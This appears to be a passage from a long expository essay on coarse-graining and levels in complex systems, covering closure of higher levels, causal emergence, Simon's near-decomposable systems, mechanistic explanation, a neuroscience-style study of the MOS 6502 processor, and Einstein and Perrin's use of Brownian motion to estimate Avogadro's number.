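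If this number is z, it falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are where, so the chain is strongly lumpable and the count is closed. One can simulate the count exactly without simulating any molecules. Setting the count now gives as much control over later counts as arranging every individual molecule would. This works only because the molecules are interchangeable. If half of them moved less readily than the rest, two arrangements with the same count could give different probabilities for later counts, and the count would no longer be closed.

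Their case study of memory uses a Hopfield network, a simple model of how a brain might store and recall patterns. It has n units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every unit affects the others. To store m patterns, one sets the strength of the connection between each pair of units by multiplying their values in each pattern, adding up the products and dividing by n. A network that starts near a stored pattern then tends to settle into it.

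The input to each unit is a sum over all the other units, which seems to require knowing the state of every one. But if we substitute the connection strengths into the sum and rearrange it, the input to unit j becomes

p_j¹Z¹ + p_j²Z² + … + p_jᵐZᵐ

where the raised numbers label the patterns, p_j¹ is the value of unit j in the first pattern, and Z¹ is the overlap between the network's present state and that pattern. The overlap is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The present state of the units therefore affects the next state only through the m overlaps, and the overlaps are closed. For a network of 400 units with five stored patterns, five numbers are enough to predict which memory it will recall as well as anyone can.

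Both results follow from equations written down in advance. Researchers aren't given a table of transition probabilities for a real gas or brain. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theory to measurements from large systems is not straightforward, because the ε-machines can be too large to estimate.

### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

In the gas, the count is closed because the molecules are interchangeable. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, generalises this. A symmetry is a way g of rearranging the detailed states that leaves the transition probabilities unchanged:

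p(g·x′ | g·x) = p(x′ | x)

Here x is the present state, x′ is the next state, and g·x is the state that x becomes after the rearrangement. Rosas proves that, for a Markov process, grouping together all the states that the symmetries turn into one another gives a closed level. In the gas, swapping two molecules is a symmetry, and swaps can turn one arrangement into another exactly when both have the same count.

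Using only some of the symmetries gives smaller groups of states, and so a more detailed level that is also closed. The coarser levels are closed relative to the finer ones, so a system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed levels.

Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks with 20 by 20 units, which stored the letters G, J and R in all eight orientations (four rotations of each letter and of its mirror image). He compared two levels, one that includes only which letter it is and one that also includes whether the letter is mirrored. He used the state of each level to predict its state 250 steps later, and these predictions were substantially better than those from random groupings with the same number of values. The proof is better evidence than this simulation, because random groupings are easy to beat and the comparison did not check whether knowing the states of the 400 units would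 improve the predictions.

A level can be closed without this kind of symmetry. In the three-state example, if the system leaves A with probability 0.1 from both state 1 and state 2, the level is closed even when the system returns from B to state 2 more often than to state 1. Swapping states 1 and 2 would then change the transition probabilities, so the swap isn't a symmetry. Exact symmetries are rare outside physics. Nerve cells of one type are similar but not interchangeable, and neither are the customers of a bank, so we should expect most of the levels that biologists and economists use to be nearly but not exactly closed.

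### Levels that are almost closed

There are several ways to measure how far a level is from closed, and they can disagree. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) deals with networks of N nodes that can each be in M states, which gives Mᴺ detailed states, too many to follow. The method fits a single set of block-to-block rates to the rates at which each detailed state moves into each block. If no set fits exactly, it uses the one with the smallest total squared error, and that error is the discrepancy.

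Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, use the worst case instead. They compare two ways to make a prediction. The first runs the detailed system for a step and then coarse-grains the result, while the second coarse-grains the starting state and then applies a higher-level rule. Their closure error is the largest gap between the two results across all detailed states. The definition is the useful part of the paper, because the simulations only tried out the procedure.

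The leaky three-state system shows why the choice matters. When states 1 and 2 are equally common, the best single probability of leaving A is 0.2, which is wrong by 0.1 for either state. If state 2 instead makes up only one per cent of the time in A, the leak given A falls from 0.047 bits to about 0.002, so by this measure the level is very nearly closed. But a higher-level rule fitted to the data would now put the probability of leaving at about 0.1. Its average error would be close to zero, but it would be wrong by 0.2 whenever the system is in state 2, which is double the previous worst error. Someone who wants good forecasts most of the time can ignore state 2, but an engineer who has to guarantee that the system won't suddenly leave A must account for it.

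*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) lists three responses to a leak: adding some detail from inside the blocks to the higher-level description, letting predictions depend on history, and accepting an approximate level. In the three-state system, splitting A into its two states removes the leak but leaves no higher level. Keeping track of how long the system has been in A reduces the leak by about a quarter. If predictions within a few per cent are good enough, the simplest choice is to leave the blocks as they are.

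### How a level can pass the test and still be useless

A level can satisfy the closure condition trivially. Suppose Z consists only of pure noise from the detailed system. Z cannot be predicted from its own past or from anything else, so both sides of the condition are zero and the level passes. A level that puts every detailed state into one block also passes, because its future is always certain. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, make a similar criticism of tests of consistency between levels, and they also require that some specified property improve at the higher level.

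Rosas and colleagues instead look at the ε-machine. If it has only one state, the level's past makes no difference to its future, and they call the level trivial. Their examples include two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and follow a simple rule. Here the ends of the row are joined to form a ring. Under rule 60, each cell's new value is 1 if its own value and one neighbour's add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. Every cell contributes to two sums, so the number of 1s is always even after the first step. Under rule 150, the sum includes both neighbours, so every cell contributes to three sums and the number of 1s stays odd or even, depending on how it began. After the first step, whether the number is odd or even never changes in either system, so it can be predicted without knowing the individual cells. Under rule 60 it is the same for every starting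 row, which makes this level trivial, while under rule 150 it preserves one bit of information about the starting row.

A more serious problem is that closure in observed data doesn't guarantee closure under intervention. Suppose the leaky three-state system starts in state 1 and always returns from B to state 1. State 2 never appears in the recording, so the estimated leak is zero. An engineer who relies on this estimate and then puts the system into state 2 will find that it leaves A three times as fast as she expected. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* makes the general point that a higher-level model can fit the historical frequencies perfectly and still fail for starting states that history didn't include.

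Data can also mislead when X leaves out part of the system. A barometer's reading helps to predict rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Rosas and colleagues accept that their causal closure guarantees something about interventions only if the detailed description covers the whole system. Otherwise the causal states are causes only in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, meaning that they give the best predictions available from the recorded data. A zero leak in a recording is therefore a good reason to do an experiment that changes the detailed state while keeping the higher-level state the same, as in a test for conditional irrelevance.

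Investigators also have to find a grouping worth testing. There are 5 ways to divide three states into blocks, 52 ways for five states, 115,975 for ten, and about 52 trillion for twenty, so nobody can try them all for a large system. Algorithms exist for finding lumpable groupings from a table of transition probabilities, including some that tolerate small errors, and Rosas and colleagues propose running them on causal states. Some of these algorithms tend to stop at trivial groupings, so researchers have added random changes that help them move past those groupings.

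With so many candidates, some groupings will look closed in a limited recording just by chance, so the best one needs testing on new data. A short recording can also make a closed grouping seem to leak, because chance patterns usually push the estimate of mutual information above zero even when the true value is zero. One remedy is to shuffle the detailed states among all the moments that had the same higher-level state. This removes any real leak, so any leak still measured after shuffling indicates how much of the original estimate was due to chance.

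### Whether a higher level can have more causal power

At best, a closed level leaves out nothing needed to predict its own future. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that a higher level can have more causal power than the detail that realises it, which he calls causal emergence. The version he and his colleagues published in 2013 uses effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's state and the state that follows when the system is set to each of its states equally often.

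Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in state 4. The effective information of this detailed system is 0.81 bits. If the first three states are merged into one block, the system always stays in whichever block it is in, and setting the two blocks equally often gives an effective information of 1 bit. Merging removes the noise, which raises effective information by more than having fewer states lowers it. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) includes a similar example with a gain of 0.45 bits.

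The gain depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. Setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, while setting the two blocks equally often puts it there half the time. If an experimenter working with the detailed states also chose state 4 half the time, she would get 1 bit as well. If both experimenters chose it a quarter of the time, both would get 0.81 bits.

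The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection of this kind. Merging states can't increase mutual information, so under the observed frequencies the higher level never has more of it than the lower level. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Renzo Comolatti and Hoel accept this for effective information as a whole, but reply that some individual transitions still show a gain under the observed frequencies, and that other measures of causation show gains too.

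Hoel has a good reason for not using the observed frequencies alone. If a circuit copies its own value and has always held a 1, its record can't show that the earlier 1 was necessary for the later one. That depends on what would have happened with a 0. But this is only a reason to include states that rarely or never occur, and many distributions other than the uniform one would include them. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the related criticism that there is no empirical basis for preferring a uniform distribution. It also describes the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's argument that Hoel's theory shows that higher-level explanations are more informative, but not that higher levels have new causal powers.

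In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaces effective information as the basis of the theory with sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how unlikely the effect is without that cause), along with entropy-based versions of both. The old theory picked out a single best level, whereas the new one follows a path from the detailed system upwards, merging more states at each step, and measures what each level adds. With the entropy-based versions, the four-state system scores 0.41 out of 1 at its most detailed level. Merging two of its three noisy states adds 0.17, and merging the third with them adds 0.42. But Hoel still sets the states at each level equally often, so the objection about frequencies also applies to the new theory.

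Effective information can also be high for a level that leaks, so searching for the grouping that maximises it can select one that leaks. This happens because setting a system to "block A" means averaging over the detailed states in A, which hides any differences between their futures. In his 2025 paper, Hoel discards groupings whose behaviour is inconsistent with the detailed system, which should exclude the worst cases.

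*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* recommends fitting models at both levels to comparable data and comparing their performance on new cases of the same task. With unlimited data, the two models of the four-state system would tie, because the detailed state predicts the next block no better than the current block does. With a short recording, the coarse model would have an advantage because it estimates two probabilities rather than twelve.

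## Dividing a system into parts

Coarse-graining groups a system's states. Explaining how the system works also requires grouping its components, for example by deciding which of a processor's transistors together make up an adder. Trying every grouping is impractical for components, as it is for states, so it is easier to start with how strongly the components affect one another.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

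In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. He argued that over a short time each part behaves almost independently of the others, and that over a long time the others affect it only through aggregates such as totals or averages. Simon and Albert Ando had published the mathematics behind this in 1961, illustrating it with a building.

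A building has outer walls that let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days.

Two rooms with two cubicles each are enough to show why. Let a₁ and a₂ be the temperatures of the cubicles in room A, and b₁ and b₂ those in room B. Heat flows between two cubicles at a rate equal to their temperature difference times a coupling, which is 1 within a room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. With time in hours, the temperatures in room A change at these rates:

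a₁: (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁) + 0.01(b₂ − a₁)

a₂: (a₁ − a₂) + 0.01(b₁ − a₂) + 0.01(b₂ − a₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms for room B, so the difference a₁ − a₂ shrinks at a rate of 2.02 times its size per hour. Averaging the two lines cancels the terms for the partition, because one cubicle gains whatever heat the other loses through it. If A and B are the average temperatures of the rooms, A changes at the rate 0.02(B − A) and B at the rate 0.02(A − B), so the difference between the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.04 times its size per hour. Differences within a room therefore halve about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 17 hours to halve, roughly fifty times as long.

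| Time | Cubicles in room A | Cubicles in room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30.0° and 20.0° | 16.0° and 10.0° |
| 2 hours | 24.6° and 24.5° | 13.5° and 13.4° |
| 24 hours | 21.3° and 21.3° | 16.7° and 16.7° |
| 100 hours | 19.1° and 19.1° | 18.9° and 18.9° |

After two hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict everything that follows.

In this building the room averages form a closed level from the start, because their equations don't contain the individual cubicle temperatures. This depends on every coupling between the rooms being the same. Suppose instead that the rooms touch only at the wall between a₂ and b₁, with a coupling of 0.04. Room A has the same average whether its cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees or at 20 and 30, but it loses more heat if the warm cubicle is beside the shared wall, and its average ends up about a tenth of a degree lower. This is a small leak,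 and almost all of it happens in the first two hours. Afterwards the cubicle by the wall stays slightly cooler than its neighbour, by an amount determined by the two averages.

The separation disappears if the links between parts are too strong. With a coupling of 0.3 between cubicles in different rooms, the two rates would be 2.6 and 1.2, and there would be hardly any period in which each room had a single temperature but the rooms still differed. Weak links can also add up. In a building with 101 such rooms and a coupling of 0.01 between every pair of cubicles in different rooms, each cubicle would have a total coupling of 2 to the other rooms and only 1 to its neighbour in the same room. The rates would then be 4 and about 2. Simon avoids this problem by assuming that most things have almost no connection with most other things, which he calls the "empty world hypothesis". This assumption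 is plausible for rooms, but less obviously so for nerve cells with thousands of connections each.

To find parts in a real system, an investigator can list how strongly each pair of components interacts, then group the components that interact strongly. Simon does this for chemistry. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds, and other forces between molecules are weaker still. If we count only covalent bonds, the parts are molecules. Including hydrogen bonds makes the parts larger, so that the two strands of a DNA molecule become one part instead of two. The size of the parts therefore depends on how strong an interaction must be to count, and a system may have several good thresholds.

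The list has to record interactions rather than positions. In physics and biology, parts that interact strongly are usually close together, but telephone wires and nerve fibres allow strong interactions over long distances. A part may also interact strongly with nearly all the others. Simon's example is consumption, which affects most industries in an economy, so an economist has to treat it separately even if the industries themselves divide neatly.

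Simon also thought that near-decomposable systems should be common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each had 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rang, an unfinished watch by Tempus fell to pieces. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he lost only the one he was working on. If there is a one per cent chance of an interruption each time a part goes in, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

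He did not take the number seriously as an estimate for evolution. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver discuss the objection that evolution does not assemble organisms one component at a time. They reply that the argument only needs modular systems to be more stable, and that they are, partly because one component can be damaged and repaired without disturbing the rest. This is a good reason to look for modular components in an organism, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular organ has them.

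### From parts to a mechanism

A table of interaction strengths shows where a system might be divided, but not what the parts do. Philosophers of science known as the new mechanists have described how biologists work out what the parts do. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson called the two central steps decomposition and localisation. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver later wrote the best-known definition of a mechanism, which says that a mechanism must produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one.

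Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, illustrates the procedure with a nerve cell. The investigator begins by describing the behaviour to be explained. The cell releases neurotransmitter, a chemical signal, at one end when, and only when, neurotransmitter reaches the branches at the other end. This describes the cell as a black box with an input and an output.

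Next she breaks the behaviour down into simpler operations that would produce it in the right order. The cell has to detect the incoming chemical, turn it into a signal, carry that signal along its length, and release a chemical in response. At this stage the operations are only a hypothesis about how the cell works.

The researcher then looks for parts that perform these operations. Receptors in the membrane detect the neurotransmitter and open, letting in sodium ions, which change the voltage across the membrane. Other channels open in response to that change and let in more sodium, carrying the signal along the cell. At the far end, calcium channels open in response to the voltage, and small packets merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter. If she can't find a part that performs some operation, she may be looking in the wrong place, or the cell may not use that operation.

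The last step is to show how the arrangement of the parts produces the behaviour. Each sodium channel is close enough to the next for its opening to trigger the next one, and the calcium channels are near the packets. Povich and Craver use the importance of arrangement to distinguish mechanisms from aggregates, whose properties are sums over their parts and stay the same however the parts are arranged. They point out that the organisation can be as simple as two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so alone.

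An investigator can then use the same procedure to explain a part. A channel, for example, opens because of how its own pieces fit together, so someone studying the channel treats it as the new black box.

### Which parts, and how much detail

Franklin-Hall objects that this account doesn't specify which parts to use. Every system can be described in many ways as organised parts that correctly connect its inputs to its outputs, and most of these descriptions are poor explanations. She gives three examples for the nerve cell.

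One description includes a slight vibration of the membrane around each receptor. If this vibration always followed the arrival of neurotransmitter but had no further effects, a model could still say that the chemical arrives, the membrane vibrates, calcium enters at the far end, and the cell releases its packets. Each stage would reliably follow the one before, but the vibration would not be a cause of the release. Mechanists can exclude it by adopting James Woodward's account of causation, since stopping only the vibration would not stop the release. Franklin-Hall thinks this is reasonable, but she points out that Woodward's account then identifies the causes, and the idea of a mechanism adds nothing to it. Some mechanists say instead that "activities", such as binding or opening, connect causes to their effects. But they also say that activities have nothing general in common, so their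 view gives no way to tell that the vibration isn't an activity.

Another description divides the cell into four parts of equal length. The signal changes the state of the first part, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitter. This is all true, but nobody would accept it as an account of how nerve cells work. The third description describes the cell atom by atom, in far more detail than any biologist would want.

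Craver has proposed several tests for a genuine component. Independent methods should be able to detect it, changing it should change other things, it should exist in healthy organisms and not just in contrived laboratory conditions, and its properties should be stable. According to Franklin-Hall, a quarter of a neuron passes all these tests. Instruments can measure its properties, and experimenters can stimulate it. An electron microscope image shows where matter is dense, but a scientist has to decide which patches count as components, so the image gives no reason to prefer the usual parts either.

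Stability looks more promising, but it is hard to say how stable a part must be. A weak requirement would exclude almost nothing, since nearly anything has some stable properties. If only the most stable parts counted, we would have to explain everything by basic physics, since even proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall offers the mechanists an intermediate version, which requires a part's relevant properties to hold under all the conditions in which the whole behaves as it does. This version still counts a quarter-neuron as a part, because its relevant property is passing on the signal, which it does whenever the neuron works.

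Craver's best-known test is mutual manipulability. A part is a component in a behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour, and setting off the behaviour can change what the part does. Damaging a quarter of the neuron can stop the release, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes the state of every quarter, so this test doesn't exclude the quarters either. Povich and Craver describe the test as sufficient but not necessary. The walls around an engine's pistons need not change while it runs, and a redundant part can fail without affecting the whole. They also mention rival tests, including one that counts a part as a component if it comes causally between the start and finish of the behaviour, but that test also includes the quarters of a neuron.

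It is similarly difficult to say how much detail an explanation should include. Bechtel and others hold that it should normally go down just one level, to the system's immediate components, and leave the workings of those components to separate explanations. This matches what biologists do. But we can't identify the immediate components until we know what counts as a component, and Franklin-Hall argues that nobody has said. It is also unclear why we should stop at one level, since if describing the components improved the explanation, describing their parts might improve it further.

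Povich and Craver say that near-decomposable mechanisms divide most naturally at the interfaces between components, which suggests a better way to identify parts. A boundary between two quarters of a neuron runs through a continuous membrane, and the channels on either side affect each other as strongly as any other neighbours do. A channel protein has a much better boundary because strong chemical bonds hold it together and it affects the signal mainly by being open or shut. Whether it is open or shut is an aggregate in Simon's sense, because many arrangements of its atoms count as "open". Interaction strengths can therefore rule out the quarters as parts, which Craver's tests cannot do.

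Atoms, proteins and whole cells may all have good boundaries, so an investigator needs more than near-decomposability to decide how much detail to include. She can use Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance. If the release depends only on whether a channel is open or shut, she doesn't need to look inside it. If two open channels let through different amounts of sodium, she does.

Quarter-neurons also may not always be bad parts. A doctor who wants to know where a damaged nerve has stopped conducting may well test it section by section, because the question is about position. Franklin-Hall considers the suggestion that good parts are the ones scientists accept, and rightly answers that this only reports what scientists do. We can avoid that fault by defining good parts relative to a question, as long as we explain why those parts answer it. She concludes that the mechanists' account is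 incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair.

### Taking apart a processor

The procedure is hard to check in biology because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Its arithmetic module contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method ought to reveal at least some of this organisation.

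Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 mapped transistors and record every one. They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, and the "behaviour" was the processor starting up each game and producing pictures.

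One experiment copied studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the processor got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference to any of them. A further 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

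Calling some of the 186 such transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might do with similar cells in a brain, would be a mistake, because transistors perform simple operations, such as adding, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor is needed only for a certain instruction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games to use that instruction before its first frame. The transistor would look specific to Donkey Kong, although a fourth game might depend on it just as much. Similarly, removing some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter might have ruined a game a minute later.

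The experiment correctly showed that forcing those transistors on stopped those games. In the mechanists' terms, it failed because Jonas and Kording tried to locate parts before they had broken the behaviour down into the right operations. No part of the chip performs an operation called "starting Donkey Kong". Each game is a long sequence of operations that involves most of the chip, and two games differ mainly in the order in which they use the same parts. Jonas and Kording say that damaging the transistors would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, perhaps by making the processor do the same sum at every step. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one.

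Their other methods had similar results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest point on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular images. Jonas and Kording looked at five of these transistors and knew from the design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity over small regions, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and did little to explain it.

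They also used the regional averages to infer which regions influenced which, in Granger's predictive sense of causation. The method correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the processor is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

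A more successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Two of these followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. An algorithm that sorted transistors in one region by their wiring also found groups with recognisable roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the clock. These are real features of the chip, and an investigator could use them to design further experiments. However, an investigator could not learn from any of these features that the processor fetches instructions and carries them out.

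The natural objection to comparing a brain with a processor is that brains are noisy, can reassign functions after damage, and have hundreds of types of cell, while this chip has one type of transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution in generalising from one to the other. They also acknowledge that removing a single cell can have marked and informative effects in worms and flies. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and has no noise, and investigators can run any experiment they like on it. Their results are limited because they tested what they call the "naïve use" of each method. Working neuroscientists combine methods and test hypotheses about what a region does, which Jonas and Kording mostly did not do.

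Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a more systematic approach, in which researchers work out what each module does and then use the wiring to put them together. This could produce a description of the chip that would satisfy an electrical engineer. According to the commentary, the approach is hard to start on the brain because, although we have a good physical account of a single neuron, we don't know what the modules above it are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy like a processor's.

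### When no division is clean

William Wimsatt expects that some systems don't have such a hierarchy. He describes a progression from systems that divide neatly into levels, through systems that can be divided in several overlapping ways, to causal thickets, where people can't agree on how to divide the system.

Wimsatt places what he calls perspectives in the middle of this range. A perspective is a set of variables for describing a system and dividing it into parts. It is enough to solve some problems but is admittedly incomplete. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are three perspectives on an organism. Each divides the organism into different parts, and the parts of one are not made of the parts of another. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round. People using the three perspectives may still agree that the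 organism consists of molecules and that the parts they describe belong to one organism. They disagree only about how to divide what lies between the molecules and the whole organism.

Simon's building can illustrate how a system may have two equally good divisions. If four cubicles form a square and each shares equally thin walls with two others, the north and south pairs make two reasonable rooms, but so do the east and west pairs. The temperature difference between north and south fades exactly as fast as that between east and west, so the flow of heat gives no reason to prefer either division. Someone studying the effect of sunlight on the south side would divide the building into north and south rooms, while someone studying a wind from the west would divide it into east and west rooms.

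Perspectives work well as long as the problems in each can be solved without the others. As systems become more complex, answering more of the interesting questions requires information from several perspectives at once. If researchers often have to combine the same few perspectives, they may form a new field, such as psycholinguistics, around the shared problems. If nearly every question crosses the boundaries between perspectives, it becomes unclear which perspective a question belongs to, and the perspectives turn into what Wimsatt calls a thicket. He counts psychology, social life and most of neurophysiology as thickets.

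He attributes this partly to the number of ways complex things can affect one another. A person has many more properties than an atom, and each property is a possible route for an interaction. Some routes connect very different scales. The human eye can detect a single photon, and a person may then act on what she has seen, so an event that would normally average out can change what a whole organism does. Evolution also favours prey that behave less predictably, because predators and parasites benefit from exploiting any regularity in their prey's behaviour.

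Wimsatt says one can recognise a thicket by the disputes around it, an unusually large share of which concern definitions, methods and how to divide the system. He adds that people claim an ever wider scope for their theories even as those theories account less well for their own subject. These signs are suggestive, but young sciences also argue about definitions, and some of them later find good parts. Better evidence would be measurements of the interactions showing that no grouping makes them much stronger within parts than between them. Wimsatt admits that he has defined thickets mainly by what they lack.

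In 1962, Simon considered the related worry that some important complex systems might not be hierarchical, and that we might largely fail to notice or understand them because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power. He left open how far we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, and how far it only seems hierarchical because we overlook what isn't. Povich and Craver accept that some mechanisms have no intermediate parts. In a regular network of simple units, for example, there may be nothing worth naming between the single unit and the behaviour of the whole network.

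Wimsatt allows that, even in a thicket, local problems in neurophysiology and psychology are occasionally orderly enough to treat within one level or perspective. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the kick that follows depends mainly on a stretch sensor in the muscle, a sensory nerve cell, a motor nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle itself. An investigator can identify these parts and explain the reflex without deciding how to divide the rest of the nervous system. Explaining why the same patient kicks a ball would involve far more of that system.

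## Learning about lower levels from effects that leak upward

If a memory cell always keeps its bit, someone who can read only the bit learns nothing about the cell's voltage. Investigators learn about such hidden detail when it starts to affect something they can see.

Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its own substance and organisation) and the outer environment in which it works. If the artefact is well adapted, its behaviour depends mostly on its task and surroundings. For example, a weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock show the same time. Economists can often predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how its managers make decisions.

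The properties of the inner system "show through" when adaptation reaches its limits. In normal use, a bridge is a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and we learn how strong its materials are only when someone overloads it. Simon's other example is a motor that has to reverse quickly. Its behaviour shows only what its users require of it, unless they need it to reverse faster than it can. Then the delay depends on the motor's own physics.

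The failure of an overloaded bridge fits the definition of a leak. A steel bridge and a wooden one may carry cars equally well for years, so describing both as level surfaces does not distinguish them. A 40-tonne lorry, however, may break only the wooden one. Simon adds that such failures mainly reveal the parts of the inner structure that limited performance. If the bridge fails at one rusted bolt, an engineer learns how much that bolt could bear, but she learns only that the other bolts had not failed yet.

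Breaking a bridge to study it is also expensive. Some lower-level effects leak upward all the time, and an investigator only has to measure them.

### Counting molecules by watching a grain

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown reported that microscopic particles in water never stop jiggling. They move because molecules hit each particle from every side and the hits do not quite cancel out. Everyday physics describes a glass of still water by its temperature, pressure and viscosity, with nothing in it moving. Two samples can match in all three properties but have different arrangements of molecules, so particles that start in the same place in each sample will soon be in different places. Brownian motion is a leak because it depends on this arrangement, which the large-scale description leaves out.

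Some scientists still doubted that molecules existed when Einstein (1905), in *On the Motion of Small Particles Suspended in Liquids at Rest*, calculated how large this leak should be. He first imagined a force pushing the particles in one direction. They pile up until as many spread back by diffusion as the force pushes forward. Setting the two flows equal gives the diffusion coefficient, D, which measures how fast the particles spread:

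D = RT / (6πηaN)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of the particles. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (a mole of water is about 18 grams). The calculation assumes that suspended particles exert the same kind of pressure as dissolved molecules, and that the usual law for the drag on a sphere holds for them.

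Einstein then considered a single particle moving at random. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the average of its squared displacement along one axis, λ², grows in proportion to time: λ² = 2Dt. Putting the two results together gives

λ² = RTt / (3πηaN)

The displacement depends on N because a larger number of smaller molecules would hit the particle more evenly. If N were a hundred times larger, the particle would move only a tenth as far, and in a perfectly continuous liquid it wouldn't move at all.

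For a sphere with a radius of 0.5 micrometres in water at 293 K (20 °C), the formula predicts a root-mean-square displacement of about 5.1 micrometres along one axis in 30 seconds, ten times the sphere's radius. Someone who measured this displacement could reverse the calculation. In metres, kilograms and seconds, with 5.07 micrometres as the more exact figure,

N = (8.314 × 293 × 30) / (3π × 0.001002 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × (5.07 × 10⁻⁶)²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²³

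She would need a microscope, a clock, a thermometer and the known viscosity of water, but would not need to see a molecule.

Einstein's choice of displacement rather than speed was important because a particle's apparent speed depends on how often the observer looks. Its path has far more turns than anyone can follow. The sphere that moves 5.1 micrometres in 30 seconds moves about 0.51 micrometres in 0.3 seconds, which makes it seem ten times as fast.

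Victor Henri made the first precise test in 1908 by filming grains of natural latex. According to *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007), he found that their displacement grew with the square root of time, as predicted, but was three times too large. Since N is inversely proportional to the square of the displacement, his results would have made N nine times too small. Jean Perrin, who obtained much better results soon afterwards, considered Henri's method correct and could not say what had gone wrong.

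Perrin had the advantage of knowing the size of his grains. His *Atoms* (1916) describes how he repeatedly spun a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin, in a centrifuge, and after several months had a few tenths of a gram of grains of nearly equal size. He then marked the positions of individual grains every 30 seconds. In a set of 500 displacements, grains with a radius of 0.367 micrometres had a root-mean-square displacement of 7.84 micrometres across the microscope slide, or about 5.5 along one axis. At 20 °C, that gives a value of about 6.9 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number, N. In his most careful series, Perrin followed whichever grain first appeared in the centre of his view instead of choosing the most visible grains, which tended to be slightly too large.

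In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) reported values of Avogadro's number between 5.5 and 7.2 × 10²³ from several series of measurements. Across these series, the viscosity of the liquid varied by a factor of 125, and the heaviest grains weighed about 70,000 times as much as the lightest. His best value was 6.9 × 10²³ until his colleague René Costantin noticed that grains move more slowly near a wall. Perrin's grains had started only 6 micrometres above the bottom of the container, and their slower movement led to an overestimate of the number. Measurements further from the walls gave 6.4 × 10²³, about six per cent above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³.

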